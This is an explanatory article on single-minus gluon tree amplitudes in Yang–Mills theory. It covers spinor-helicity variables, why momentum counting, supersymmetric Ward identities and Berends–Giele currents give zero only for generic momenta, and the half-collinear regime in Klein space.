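# Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes: why they were thought to vanish, and the half-collinear regime where they do not

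## What is a single-minus gluon tree amplitude?

Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. To find the probability that a collision between given gluons produces a particular set of outgoing gluons, physicists compute a complex number called the scattering amplitude and take its squared magnitude. Each gluon has either positive or negative helicity, which is its spin along its direction of motion. A single-minus gluon tree amplitude is the leading approximation to the scattering amplitude when one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity.

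For decades physicists thought the single-minus gluon tree amplitude was zero for more than three gluons. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, showed that this is true only when the momenta have no special alignment. The amplitude is nonzero for certain alignments, which exist for complex momenta or in a spacetime with two time directions. They also gave a formula, first conjectured by an OpenAI model, for one family of cases.

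### Tree diagrams

Physicists usually compute amplitudes by adding up Feynman diagrams. Each diagram shows one way the process can happen. Its lines stand for particles, and the vertices where lines meet stand for interactions. Standard rules turn each diagram into an algebraic expression. An internal line contributes a propagator, essentially one divided by the square of the momentum flowing along that line.

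Gluons, unlike photons, interact directly with one another, three or four at a time. Yang–Mills theory describes these interactions. When two gluons scatter into two gluons, four diagrams contribute at lowest order. In three of them, the gluons join in pairs through an internal gluon, and in the fourth, all four meet at a point. None of the four has a closed loop, so physicists call them trees. Each loop adds two powers of the coupling constant g, which measures the strength of the force, so trees dominate when g is small.

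### Helicity, with every gluon outgoing

No observer can overtake a massless particle, so all observers agree on a gluon's helicity. As Physics Today's *Lovely as a Tree Amplitude* (2004) explains, theorists assign helicities as if every particle were outgoing. They therefore reverse the momentum of an incoming gluon and label the gluon with the opposite of its physical helicity. With this convention, the momenta of all n gluons add up to zero.

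The single-minus amplitude A(1⁻, 2⁺, …, n⁺) describes several processes, depending on which gluons are incoming. If gluon 1 is incoming and the rest are outgoing, it describes a gluon of physically positive helicity decaying into n−1 gluons of positive helicity. If gluons 1 and 2 are both incoming, it describes two gluons of opposite helicity colliding to produce only positive-helicity gluons.

Mangano and Parke point out in *Multi-Parton Amplitudes in Gauge Theories* that different helicity patterns do not interfere, so one squares the amplitude for each pattern separately and adds the results. A pattern with zero amplitude therefore contributes nothing to the sum. When there are few gluons, this can eliminate a large share of the patterns. Four gluons have 16 helicity patterns. If the amplitude vanishes for patterns with no minus or one minus, and for their mirror images with no plus or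 one plus, then 10 of the 16 need no calculation.

### Colour order

Gluons also carry colour, the strong-force counterpart of electric charge. Nature has eight gluon colour states, though theorists usually work with a general number of colours N, which gives N² − 1 gluons. At tree level the colour separates cleanly from everything else:

full amplitude = gⁿ⁻² × (sum over cyclic orderings of) Tr(T₁T₂⋯Tₙ) × A(1, 2, …, n)

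Each T is a matrix that encodes the colour of one gluon, and Tr is the trace of their product, the sum of its diagonal entries. The factor A(1, 2, …, n) is the colour-ordered amplitude, which depends only on momenta and helicities. Cyclically permuting the matrices leaves the trace unchanged, so n gluons have (n−1)! distinct orderings, which gives 6 for four gluons and 120 for six.

Working with one ordering at a time reduces the number of diagrams. Dixon (2011), in *Scattering amplitudes*, notes that a colour-ordered amplitude receives contributions only from diagrams that one can draw on a plane with the external gluons in the given order. For the order 1, 2, 3, 4, this removes the diagram in which gluons 1 and 3 join first and leaves three of the four. With five gluons, 10 of the 25 diagrams remain. There are also fewer possible denominators. The amplitude can blow up where (p₁ + p₂)²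 goes to zero, because gluons 1 and 2 are neighbours, but not where (p₁ + p₃)² does.

Brandhuber, Plefka and Travaglini (2022), in *The SAGEX Review on Scattering Amplitudes*, list several relations among the amplitudes for different orderings. Reversing the order multiplies the amplitude by (−1)ⁿ. If one gluon moves through every position among the others, the resulting amplitudes add up to zero, because their sum describes a photon in that gluon's place, and photons do not couple to gluons. Relations like these are a useful test of any proposed formula, since a wrong one will rarely satisfy them all.

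### Spinors and brackets

So far the momenta have been ordinary four-component vectors, with an energy E and three spatial components. The simplicity of gluon amplitudes only shows up in other variables. Arrange the four components in a two-by-two matrix with rows

(E − p_z, −p_x + i p_y) and (−p_x − i p_y, E + p_z).

Its determinant is E² − p_x² − p_y² − p_z², which is the square of the particle's mass (in units where the speed of light is 1). A gluon has no mass, so the determinant is zero. A nonzero two-by-two matrix with zero determinant is always the product of a column and a row, and hence

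p = λλ̃.

The two-component objects λ and λ̃ are spinors. Only their product, the momentum, is physical. Multiplying λ by a number t and dividing λ̃ by t leaves the momentum unchanged but multiplies the amplitude by t² for a minus gluon and by t⁻² for a plus gluon, so one can read the helicities off a formula by counting spinors.

From two gluons i and j one can form two antisymmetric products, one for each kind of spinor. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the components of a spinor, the angle bracket is

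⟨ij⟩ = (λᵢ)₂(λⱼ)₁ − (λᵢ)₁(λⱼ)₂,

and the square bracket [ij] is the same expression with λ̃ in place of λ. Each changes sign when i and j trade places, and each vanishes when its two spinors are proportional. Together they give the square of the summed momentum:

(pᵢ + pⱼ)² = ⟨ij⟩[ij].

This is the sign convention of Guevara and colleagues. Much of the literature, including the reviews by Dixon and by Brandhuber and colleagues, uses the opposite sign for the square bracket and so has ⟨ij⟩[ji] instead. The choice doesn't affect the physics, but a formula copied from one paper to another can have the wrong sign.

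A small example, with real numbers throughout. Let gluon i have λ = (1, 3) and λ̃ = (2, 10), and let gluon j have λ = (1, 1) and λ̃ = (1, 4). Then

- ⟨ij⟩ = 3·1 − 1·1 = 2
- [ij] = 10·1 − 2·4 = 2

so (pᵢ + pⱼ)² should be 4. To check this directly, multiply out the matrices. The momentum of i has rows (2, 10) and (6, 30), and the momentum of j has rows (1, 4) and (1, 4). Each has determinant zero, as it must for a massless particle. Their sum has rows (3, 14) and (7, 34), with determinant 102 − 98 = 4.

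If λ for gluon i changes from (1, 3) to (1, 1), the same as for gluon j, and everything else stays fixed, the angle bracket becomes zero while the square bracket is still 2. This is possible because λ and λ̃ are real and independent in this example, as they can be in a spacetime with two time directions. In ordinary spacetime, λ̃ is the complex conjugate of λ, up to a sign, so the two brackets have the same magnitude and vanish only together, when the two gluons travel in exactly the same direction.

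### Polarization vectors and the reference spinor

Helicity enters the Feynman rules through a polarization vector ε for each external gluon, the analogue of the direction in which the electric field of a light wave oscillates. In spinor language the vectors for a minus gluon j and a plus gluon k are

ε⁻ = √2 |r]⟨j| / [rj]

ε⁺ = √2 |k]⟨r| / ⟨rk⟩

where ⟨j| is another way of writing λ for gluon j, and |k] is λ̃ for gluon k. The letter r marks a reference spinor. It belongs to no particle in the process, and whoever does the calculation may pick it freely, with a different choice for each gluon if that helps.

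Why is an arbitrary object allowed in a physical formula? A gluon has two helicity states, but ε is a vector with four components, so the description contains more than the physics does. Suppose one replaces the reference spinor r by another, r′. A line of algebra shows that the polarization vector of the plus gluon changes by

√2 ⟨rr′⟩ / (⟨rk⟩⟨r′k⟩) × pₖ,

a multiple of the gluon's own momentum. Mangano and Parke derive this shift in their review. Adding a multiple of the momentum to a polarization vector is a gauge transformation, a change in the description that leaves the physics alone, and the colour-ordered amplitude is unchanged by it. Single diagrams do change. Only their sum stays put.

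Gluon i from the example above illustrates the shift. With r = (0, 1), the bracket of r with the gluon is 1, and ε⁺ is √2 times the product of (0, 1) and (2, 10). With r′ = (1, 1), the bracket is −2, and ε⁺ is √2 times the product of (−1/2, −1/2) and (2, 10). The second ε⁺ minus the first is −1/√2 times the product of (1, 3) and (2, 10), which is −1/√2 times the gluon's momentum.

This freedom makes hand calculation feasible, since a good choice of r sets many terms to zero at once. However, r must not be proportional to the gluon's own λ (or λ̃, for a minus gluon), because the denominator ⟨rk⟩ or [rj] would then be zero and the polarization vector would be undefined. This restriction is usually a technicality, but it matters a great deal in the single-minus case.

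### The textbook table

Sorted by the number of minus gluons, the tree amplitudes as textbooks give them look like this:

| Minus gluons | Colour-ordered tree amplitude |
|---|---|
| None | Zero |
| One | Zero, except for three gluons |
| Two | The Parke–Taylor formula, a single term |
| Three or more, with at least two plus gluons | Nonzero, and usually longer |

The arguments for the zeros come from supersymmetry and from counting momenta in Feynman diagrams. Physicists call the amplitudes in the third row maximally helicity violating, or MHV, because two minus gluons appeared to be the fewest a tree amplitude could have without vanishing.

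If a and b are the two minus gluons, the MHV amplitude is

A(1⁺, …, a⁻, …, b⁻, …, n⁺) = i ⟨ab⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⋯⟨n1⟩),

times a delta function that enforces conservation of momentum. Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor proposed the formula in 1986, and Fritz Berends and Walter Giele proved it two years later. The colour ordering is plain to see in the denominator, which contains one angle bracket for each pair of neighbours. So are the helicities. A minus gluon's spinor appears four times on top and twice below, which gives the required factor t², and a plus gluon's appears only below, twice. No square brackets appear at all.

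To see why one term impressed people, consider what it replaces. Brandhuber and colleagues tabulate the number of tree diagrams for two gluons scattering into two or more:

| Gluons in total | Tree diagrams |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 220 |
| 7 | 2,485 |
| 8 | 34,300 |
| 9 | 559,405 |
| 10 | 10,525,900 |
| 11 | 224,449,225 |

The number of diagrams grows factorially with the number of gluons, and each diagram involves a lot of algebra. SLAC Today (2016) put it at about a page per diagram for eight gluons. Even for five gluons, *String-Based Perturbative Methods for Gauge Theories* prints the colour-ordered amplitude in conventional notation only to show that it is unreadable. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Feynman Diagrams and the Evolution of Particle Physics*, the six-gluon process, which has 220 diagrams, occurs several hundred times a second at the Large Hadron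 Collider. For eleven gluons, two of them minus, the sum of more than 200 million diagrams simplifies for each colour ordering to one fraction with eleven brackets in the denominator. This simplicity is not apparent from the diagrams. Much of their algebra comes from redundant components of the polarization vectors, which cancel in the end, and theorists have spent much of the time since 1986 looking for methods that avoid these extra terms from the start.

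Next to that success, the row above it in the table attracted little attention. It does contain one exception, though, and the exception is instructive. When only three gluons take part, conservation of momentum makes the sum of any two momenta equal to minus the third, so (pᵢ + pⱼ)² = 0 for every pair, and therefore ⟨ij⟩[ij] = 0. In ordinary spacetime both brackets vanish and there is nothing left to build an amplitude from. If λ and λ̃ are independent, however, all the angle brackets can vanish while the square brackets survive. For plus gluons a and b and a minus gluon c, the amplitude is then proportional to

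[ab]³ / ([bc] [ca]),

which is not zero. Physicists knew this well. The three-gluon amplitudes are the seeds from which a standard recursive method builds all the larger ones.

For four or more gluons, the single-minus tree amplitude continued to be listed as zero. Miller (2026), in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, still lists it that way, but adds a footnote that cites the recent work and corrects the claim that these amplitudes are identically zero. The usual argument assumes generic momenta, with no special alignment of directions and energies, as OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) explains. The three-gluon single-minus amplitude is nonzero only when every angle bracket is zero, which violates that assumption. Guevara and colleagues reopened the question of whether amplitudes with four or more gluons can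 also be nonzero when the momenta are not generic.

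## Why were these amplitudes taken to be zero?

Physicists had three arguments that a single-minus tree amplitude with four or more gluons is zero. The first relies on counting the momenta in Feynman diagrams, the second on a symmetry between gluons and hypothetical partner particles of spin ½, and the third on adding up the diagrams explicitly. All three are correct for generic momenta, for which no bracket between two gluons vanishes, but each contains a step that fails if certain angle brackets are zero.

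### Counting momenta

The counting argument shows that the amplitude is zero without evaluating any diagrams. A colour-ordered amplitude is a number, while polarization vectors and momenta have four components each. Every term of every diagram contains each of the n polarization vectors exactly once, so each must form a dot product with a momentum or another polarization vector.

The momenta in the numerator come from the vertices, because in Feynman gauge, a standard choice for the form of the propagator, propagators affect only the denominator. A three-gluon vertex contributes one momentum and a four-gluon vertex contributes none. The smallest tree has three gluons and one vertex, so it has one momentum. Another gluon can attach either to a line, which creates a new three-gluon vertex and adds one momentum, or to an existing three-gluon vertex, which turns it into a four-gluon vertex and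 removes one. A tree with n gluons therefore has at most n−2 momenta in its numerator, as Elvang and Huang (2013) also find in *Scattering Amplitudes*.

With n polarization vectors and at most n−2 momenta, at least two polarization vectors must pair with each other. If all the dot products between polarization vectors are zero, so is the amplitude.

These dot products depend on the reference spinors. Let a and b be plus gluons with references r and r′, and let s be the reference for the minus gluon 1. From the polarization vectors given earlier,

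ε⁺(a) · ε⁺(b) = ⟨rr′⟩[ab] / (⟨ra⟩⟨r′b⟩)

ε⁻(1) · ε⁺(a) = ⟨1r⟩[sa] / ([s1]⟨ra⟩)

Now choose the minus gluon's own spinor |1⟩ as the reference for every plus gluon. The numerators then contain ⟨11⟩, which is zero, so every dot product between polarization vectors vanishes. Every term in every diagram is zero, and

A(1⁻, 2⁺, …, n⁺) = 0.

For four gluons, the diagram with a four-gluon vertex has no momenta in its numerator, so its four polarization vectors are contracted with each other. The other two diagrams each have two momenta and four polarization vectors in the numerator, so at least two of the polarization vectors are contracted with each other. With |1⟩ as reference, these contractions are zero and each of the three diagrams vanishes separately. The individual diagrams generally don't vanish with another reference, but their sum still does.

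The choice of reference is the step that requires generic momenta. It puts ⟨1a⟩ in the denominator of the polarization vector of each plus gluon a, so it is valid only if ⟨12⟩, ⟨13⟩, …, ⟨1n⟩ are all nonzero. Guevara and colleagues include this condition when they state the argument.

The same count shows that the all-plus amplitude is zero. The restriction causes no problem there, because all the gluons can share any reference r that is not proportional to one of their own spinors, and such an r always exists. With one minus gluon and generic momenta, a common reference for the plus gluons makes all the dot products vanish only if it is proportional to |1⟩.

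In *Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently*, Dixon (1996) warns that the reference momentum for four positive-helicity gluons cannot equal an external momentum. He then sets the reference momentum of gluons 2 to n equal to the momentum of gluon 1 and concludes that the single-minus amplitude vanishes. This choice is consistent with his warning because gluon 1 has a different reference momentum, but the polarization vectors of gluons 2 to n still contain the denominators ⟨1a⟩.

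Denominators that come from a choice of reference usually cancel, which was a good reason not to worry about them. A few pages later, in a calculation with two quarks and three gluons, Dixon finds factors of 1/⟨14⟩ in individual diagrams that cancel in the sum. Since the amplitude does not depend on the reference, a singularity that the reference introduces shouldn't have any physical meaning.

The count also explains why the zeros stop at two minus gluons. Elvang and Huang take gluons 1 and 2 to be negative, use gluon n as the reference for both, and use gluon 1 as the reference for all the plus gluons. The only nonzero dot products between polarization vectors are then those of gluon 2 with the plus gluons 3 to n−1. One such product leaves n−2 polarization vectors, which equals the maximum number of momenta, and only diagrams made entirely of three-gluon vertices reach that maximum. Dixon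 does the four-gluon calculation with an equivalent choice. Only one of the three diagrams is nonzero, and it gives the Parke–Taylor formula.

### Supersymmetry

Supersymmetry is a hypothetical symmetry that pairs each particle with another whose spin differs by ½. The gluon's partner is the gluino, which is a massless particle of spin ½ in the simplest supersymmetric version of Yang–Mills theory. No experiment has found a gluino, but gluon tree amplitudes are the same whether or not the theory contains gluinos. Gluinos enter every interaction in pairs, so a gluino line cannot end inside a diagram and must either connect external gluinos or form a closed loop. A tree diagram with only external gluons has no external gluinos and no loops, so it cannot contain a gluino line.

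Any relation that supersymmetry imposes on gluon trees therefore also holds in ordinary Yang–Mills theory. Dixon goes further in his later review, pointing out that the tree amplitudes of the strong force are the same as those of the gauge theory with the most supersymmetry possible.

Physicists call relations of this kind supersymmetric Ward identities. They follow from an operator Q that generates the symmetry by turning gluons into gluinos and gluinos into gluons. Q gives zero when it acts on the vacuum. So when Q acts in turn on each operator in any string of n operators that create particles, the n resulting amplitudes sum to zero.

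The coefficients in this sum come from the structure of supersymmetry. Two supersymmetry transformations in succession amount to a shift in space and time, which momentum generates. The coefficients for a single transformation must therefore multiply to give a momentum, and spinors do exactly that, since p = λλ̃. Let q be an arbitrary spinor that selects one component of Q. Up to signs,

- a plus gluino a becomes a plus gluon, with coefficient ⟨qa⟩
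- a minus gluon 1 becomes a minus gluino, with coefficient ⟨q1⟩
- a plus gluon b becomes a plus gluino, with coefficient [qb].

For the single-minus amplitude, start with a string that contains the minus gluon 1, one plus gluino a, and plus gluons for the rest. Q can act in three places. If it acts on the gluino, the result is the single-minus gluon amplitude. If it acts on gluon 1, the result is an amplitude with a minus gluino and a plus gluino. If it acts on one of the other gluons, the result has two plus gluinos. Gluinos keep their helicity when they interact, which means that, with every particle counted as outgoing, the two ends of a gluino line have opposite helicities. Amplitudes with two plus gluinos and no other gluinos therefore vanish. What remains is

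⟨qa⟩ × A(1⁻, 2⁺, …, n⁺) ± ⟨q1⟩ × A(1⁻ and a⁺ gluinos, the rest plus gluons) = 0.

Since q is arbitrary, set it equal to |1⟩. The second term drops out, leaving

⟨1a⟩ × A(1⁻, 2⁺, …, n⁺) = 0.

Dixon derives the same result with different labels. His gluino is particle 1, his minus gluon is particle 2, and he sets q equal to the momentum of particle 2. His last step, concluding that the gluon amplitude vanishes, assumes generic momenta because it divides by the angle bracket between the two particles. If that bracket is zero, the identity becomes 0 = 0 and does not restrict the amplitude.

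This argument assumes less about the brackets than the count of momenta does. The count works only if ⟨12⟩, …, ⟨1n⟩ are all nonzero, because they all appear in denominators. The Ward identity holds for each plus gluon a separately, so the amplitude vanishes if at least one ⟨1a⟩ is nonzero.

The all-plus case again needs no restriction. If the string has one plus gluino and n−1 plus gluons, every term but one has two plus gluinos and vanishes. The remaining term is ⟨qa⟩ times the all-plus gluon amplitude, and we can always choose q so that ⟨qa⟩ is not zero.

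The identities also relate amplitudes that don't vanish, so the method can be checked. They require the five-particle amplitude with a minus gluino 1, a plus gluino 2, a minus gluon 3 and two plus gluons to equal ⟨23⟩/⟨13⟩ times the corresponding gluon amplitude. The quark calculation with the 1/⟨14⟩ factors tests this, because a quark and a gluino behave alike once colour is stripped off. Dixon does that calculation with Feynman diagrams, without using supersymmetry, and gets ⟨23⟩/⟨13⟩ times the Parke–Taylor formula.

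The identities hold with any number of loops in a supersymmetric theory, but they fail in ordinary Yang–Mills theory as soon as there is a loop. They depend on gluinos contributing to the loop, and ordinary Yang–Mills theory has no gluinos. Physicists knew long before 2026 that one-loop single-minus amplitudes are nonzero in ordinary Yang–Mills theory.

### Adding up the diagrams

Both arguments so far set an arbitrary spinor equal to |1⟩. Summing the diagrams with the reference spinor left free avoids this choice. The calculation uses the Berends–Giele current, the sum of all colour-ordered tree diagrams in which every external gluon but one is a real, massless particle. The remaining leg is off-shell, meaning that the square of its momentum need not be zero, and the current includes its propagator.

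For a single-minus amplitude, let the plus gluons 2 to n be real and let the off-shell leg stand in for the minus gluon 1. Miller works in light-cone gauge, where every gluon field has a definite helicity and every propagator joins a plus end to a minus end. The vertices in this gauge have helicities (++−), (+−−) or (++−−). A tree with v vertices has v−1 propagators, each of which uses up one minus end. If every vertex is (++−), exactly one external minus end remains, and each vertex of another type adds one more. Single-minus trees therefore contain only (++−) vertices, and all-plus trees don't exist in this gauge. Since there are many single-minus diagrams, we still need to explain why they cancel.

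To build a current, split the ordered list of gluons into a left part A and a right part B, join the current of A to the current of B at a vertex, and add up the results for all possible splits. Let P be the total momentum of the gluons in the list. Leaving out constant factors,

P² × J(A and B together) = sum over splits of V(A, B) × J(A) × J(B),

where the vertex V(A, B) is the sum of ⟨ra⟩[ab]⟨br⟩ over every gluon a in A and every gluon b in B. The process starts from single gluons, for which J(a) = 1/⟨ra⟩².

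With two gluons there is one split. The vertex is ⟨r2⟩[23]⟨3r⟩ and P² is ⟨23⟩[23]. The square bracket cancels, and up to constants

J(2, 3) = 1 / (⟨r2⟩⟨23⟩⟨r3⟩).

With three gluons there are two diagrams, since either 2 and 3 join first or 3 and 4 do. Both contain 1/P², where P is now the sum of three momenta. Any four two-component spinors satisfy the Schouten identity, which in this case is ⟨r2⟩⟨34⟩ + ⟨r4⟩⟨23⟩ = ⟨r3⟩⟨24⟩. With its help the two diagrams combine into

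J(2, 3, 4) = 1 / (⟨r2⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨r4⟩) × (⟨23⟩[23] + ⟨24⟩[24] + ⟨34⟩[34]) / P².

The sum in the second set of parentheses is just P² written out in brackets, so the last factor is 1. Each diagram has a pole at P² = 0, but their sum does not. The same cancellation happens for any number of gluons, and the general result is

J(2, …, n) = 1 / (⟨r2⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⋯⟨n−1, n⟩⟨rn⟩).

To turn the current into an amplitude, remove the propagator of the off-shell leg by multiplying by P², multiply by the polarization factor ⟨r1⟩² of the minus gluon, and let that gluon become massless:

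A(1⁻, 2⁺, …, n⁺) ∝ ⟨r1⟩² × P² × J(2, …, n), with P² → 0.

In most amplitudes the current has a pole at P² = 0 that cancels the factor P² and leaves a finite result. Here the current has no such pole, so the amplitude is zero.

This last step assumes generic momenta, because zero times J is zero only if J is finite. We can still choose r to keep the factors ⟨r2⟩ and ⟨rn⟩ nonzero, but the brackets between neighbouring plus gluons, ⟨23⟩ to ⟨n−1, n⟩, don't depend on r. If they vanish, J is infinite and the product is undefined.

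Three gluons escape the conclusion because P² is then a single product, ⟨23⟩[23], and its angle bracket cancels the one in the denominator of J(2, 3). The result is

A(1⁻, 2⁺, 3⁺) ∝ ⟨r1⟩²[23] / (⟨r2⟩⟨r3⟩),

which conservation of momentum turns into [23]³ / ([12][31]), the three-gluon amplitude given earlier. With more gluons P² is a sum of several products, and no angle bracket in the denominator of J cancels it as a whole.

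Dixon presents the current in ordinary four-vector notation and gets the same answer. In that notation the off-shell leg can take either helicity, so the absence of a pole makes both the all-plus and single-minus amplitudes vanish. He also works out the current for one minus gluon and any number of plus gluons. Only one term in that current has a pole, and that term gives the Parke–Taylor formula when the last gluon is also negative. The zero is more convincing because the same procedure gives the correct nonzero amplitude in this case.

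The current also shows that the zero does not depend on setting the reference equal to |1⟩. Miller mentions that choice only as a shortcut, since it makes the factor ⟨r1⟩² vanish immediately but puts ⟨12⟩ and ⟨1n⟩ in the denominator.

### From 1977 to the textbooks

The supersymmetric argument has the longest history. Elvang and Huang credit Marcus Grisaru, Hugh Pendleton and Peter van Nieuwenhuizen with the first study of the Ward identities, in 1977. Grisaru and Pendleton published a second paper on the subject that year, *Some properties of scattering amplitudes in supersymmetric theories*. Mangano and Parke also trace the general properties of supersymmetric amplitudes to Grisaru and his co-authors.

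Dixon says that Parke and Taylor arrived at their 1986 formula by requiring the amplitude to behave correctly when two gluons become parallel and to satisfy the relation that follows from photons not coupling to gluons. Berends and Giele introduced their currents in 1988 to prove the formula.

By then, physicists were using the zeros to simplify calculations. For five gluons in a fixed colour order, symmetries leave four helicity patterns to compute. The all-plus and single-minus patterns vanish, and the photon relation connects the other two, so Dixon concludes that only one function remains to be calculated. The zeros also simplify the next order of approximation. The leading loop correction to a probability comes from multiplying a one-loop amplitude by the tree amplitude with the same helicities, so the one-loop single-minus amplitude drops out even though it is not zero.

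Dixon also uses the zeros to explain why the Parke–Taylor formula is so simple. Tree amplitudes can have poles where an internal line carrying the momentum of three or more gluons becomes massless. Near such a pole the amplitude splits into a product of two smaller amplitudes. An MHV amplitude has two minus gluons and the internal line contributes a third, so one of the two factors has at most one minus gluon. That factor is zero, so the pole is absent and the formula's denominator contains only brackets between neighbours.

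In his 1996 lectures, Dixon gives the single-minus tree amplitude as zero for any number of gluons, with no condition on the momenta. Elvang and Huang do the same in their 2013 review. They specify generic momenta shortly afterwards, when they discuss where the poles of tree amplitudes lie. In a footnote they mention that the two spinors of a momentum become real and independent in a spacetime with two time directions. But they don't connect either point with the single-minus zeros.

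Omitting the word "generic" from the statement that these amplitudes vanish made no difference to collider physics, since experiments cannot distinguish two exactly parallel gluons from one. The condition matters for complex momenta and in spacetimes with a different number of time directions, which theorists have used increasingly since the early 2000s. Guevara and colleagues added the word in 2026, and describe the amplitudes as "often presumed to vanish".

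## What is the half-collinear regime?

By the supersymmetric argument, a single-minus amplitude with four or more gluons can be nonzero only if ⟨1a⟩ = 0 for every plus gluon a. Each λₐ is then a multiple of λ₁, so any two gluons have proportional λ spinors and all the other angle brackets vanish too. Guevara and colleagues call this set of momenta the half-collinear regime. They define it by

⟨ij⟩ = 0 for every pair of gluons i and j,

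with no condition on the square brackets.

Each gluon's momentum is a product of two spinors, p = λλ̃. In the half-collinear regime, all the λ spinors are multiples of a single spinor λ, so that λᵢ = cᵢλ for some numbers cᵢ. The regime is only "half" collinear because the λ̃ spinors can still point in different directions. If they were all proportional as well, every momentum would be a multiple of the same vector, and the gluons would be collinear in the ordinary sense.

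The momenta of any group of half-collinear gluons add up to λ times the sum of their cᵢλ̃ᵢ. This total is again a column times a row, so its determinant is zero, and a single massless particle could have the same momentum. In ordinary spacetime, by contrast, the total momentum of two massless particles with different directions always has a positive square.

### Why ordinary spacetime excludes it

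For real momenta in ordinary spacetime, which physicists call Minkowski space, λ̃ is the complex conjugate of λ up to a sign. Witten, in *Perturbative Gauge Theory As A String Theory In Twistor Space*, notes that the sign is the sign of the energy. Suppose that ⟨ij⟩ = 0, so that λⱼ = cλᵢ for some complex number c. Taking the complex conjugate gives λ̃ⱼ = ±c*λ̃ᵢ, and multiplying the two spinors gives

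pⱼ = ±|c|² pᵢ.

When two gluons are exactly parallel, ⟨ij⟩ and [ij] are both zero. Parallel gluons can conserve momentum. For example, a gluon with 10 units of energy could turn into three parallel gluons with 2, 3 and 5 units. But then all the square brackets vanish along with the angle brackets, whereas in the half-collinear regime only the angle brackets vanish.

### Klein space

A small change to the momentum matrix makes the two spinors independent. In the matrix given earlier, the component p_y always appears multiplied by i. Replace p_y by i times a real number q, and the matrix becomes real, with rows

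(E − p_z, −p_x − q) and (−p_x + q, E + p_z).

Its determinant is E² + q² − p_x² − p_z². The q² term now has the same sign as E², so q is the component along a second time direction. A real matrix with zero determinant is the product of a real column and a real row, which can be chosen independently.

Atanasov, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *(2,2) Scattering and the Celestial Torus*, call this spacetime Klein space, after the mathematician Felix Klein. To see why the half-collinear regime exists there, take λ = (1, 0) and λ̃ = (a, b). The momentum is then

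E = a/2, p_z = −a/2, q = −b/2, p_x = −b/2.

Here E² cancels p_z² and q² cancels p_x² for any a and b, so every momentum in this plane is massless. Half-collinear gluons all have momenta in one such plane. Minkowski space has only one time direction, so it has lines of massless momenta but no such planes.

Klein space is not the spacetime we live in, but physicists often calculate in other spacetimes. They commonly use Euclidean space, which has four space directions and no time, and then extend the formula they find to Minkowski space by letting its variables take complex values. Atanasov and colleagues point out that massless particles with real momenta cannot exist in Euclidean space. A massless particle's momentum must square to zero, and in Euclidean space that square is a sum of four squares, which is zero only if the momentum itself is zero. Klein space allows massless particles with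 real momenta, and three of them can interact without their momenta being parallel.

According to *Celestial Amplitudes as AdS-Witten Diagrams* (2022), modern work on amplitudes takes place at least implicitly in Klein space, since physicists vary the two spinors independently. Elvang and Huang mention the alternative of keeping the Minkowski signature and making the momenta complex. The half-collinear regime exists in that setting too. Witten considers the choice of signature largely irrelevant in perturbation theory, because amplitudes are holomorphic functions of the momenta and so extend from one signature to another. This argument works for ratios of brackets such as the Parke–Taylor formula, but it is less obvious that it works for an amplitude that is nonzero only where certain brackets are exactly zero.

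A second time direction also blurs the difference between incoming and outgoing particles. In Minkowski space, no rotation or boost can make a massless particle's positive energy negative, but in Klein space a half-turn in the plane of the two time directions does. Atanasov and colleagues find that massless particles in Klein space come from and go to a single connected region at infinity. An amplitude in Klein space describes particles that come in and scatter into nothing, which suits the convention of treating all the gluons alike.

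### Arrows in a plane

Guevara and colleagues simplify the spinors by rescaling each λ so that its first component is 1:

λᵢ = (1, zᵢ)

λ̃ᵢ = ωᵢ(1, z̃ᵢ)

The numbers zᵢ, z̃ᵢ and ωᵢ are real and independent. The first two give the gluon's direction, and ωᵢ plays the part of its energy. In this frame the brackets are

⟨ij⟩ = zᵢ − zⱼ

[ij] = ωᵢωⱼ(z̃ᵢ − z̃ⱼ)

so the half-collinear regime is simply the set of momenta for which all the zᵢ are equal. Their preprint has a misprint in the second formula, with ωᵢ twice. It appears correctly in the sequel by Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*. That paper uses the same regime for gravitons, which is possible because the definition involves only momenta and not the kind of massless particle.

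Momentum conservation also becomes simpler. In general it amounts to four equations, one for each entry of the matrix:

- the sum of ωᵢ is zero
- the sum of ωᵢz̃ᵢ is zero
- the sum of ωᵢzᵢ is zero
- the sum of ωᵢzᵢz̃ᵢ is zero.

If all the zᵢ are equal, the last two equations are multiples of the first two, so the only condition left is that the λ̃ spinors sum to zero. Since each λ̃ᵢ is a pair of real numbers, we can draw it as an arrow in a plane. A half-collinear configuration of n gluons is then a set of n arrows that form a closed polygon when placed head to tail.

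In this picture, the size of the square bracket [ij] is the area of the parallelogram with arrows i and j as sides. The bracket is positive if the shorter turn from arrow i to arrow j is clockwise and negative if anticlockwise. It vanishes only if the two arrows lie along the same line.

For a four-gluon example, let gluons 2, 3 and 4 all have ω = 1, with z̃ equal to 0, 1 and 3. Their arrows are

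λ̃₂ = (1, 0), λ̃₃ = (1, 1), λ̃₄ = (1, 3).

These add up to (3, 4), so the arrow of the minus gluon must be λ̃₁ = (−3, −4). This gives ω₁ = −3 and z̃₁ = 4/3, the average of 0, 1 and 3. With unequal energies, z̃₁ would be the average weighted by the ω of each outgoing gluon. In this frame, gluon 1 comes in and the other three go out.

All six angle brackets are zero. The square brackets are

| Pair | Square bracket |
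|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −4 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 |
| 2 and 4 | −3 |
| 3 and 4 | −2 |

For instance, [14] = (−4)·1 − (−3)·3 = 5. The three brackets [12], [13] and [14] add up to zero, as they must whenever the arrows add up to zero.

The usual variables do not distinguish this configuration from other half-collinear ones. Witten recalls that the amplitude for four massless, spinless particles depends only on the ratio of (p₁ + p₂)² to (p₁ + p₃)², or of a similar pair of squares. Here every such square is zero, so the ratio is undefined. The six square brackets still distinguish one set of arrows from another.

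Guevara and colleagues also describe the regime geometrically. A massless momentum in Klein space satisfies E² + q² = p_x² + p_z², so its two time components lie on a circle and its two space components on another of the same radius. Two angles therefore specify its direction, and the set of all directions is a torus, called the celestial torus. This torus replaces the sphere of directions in Minkowski space. *Celestial Leaf Amplitudes* (2023) uses points on the torus to label massless momenta.

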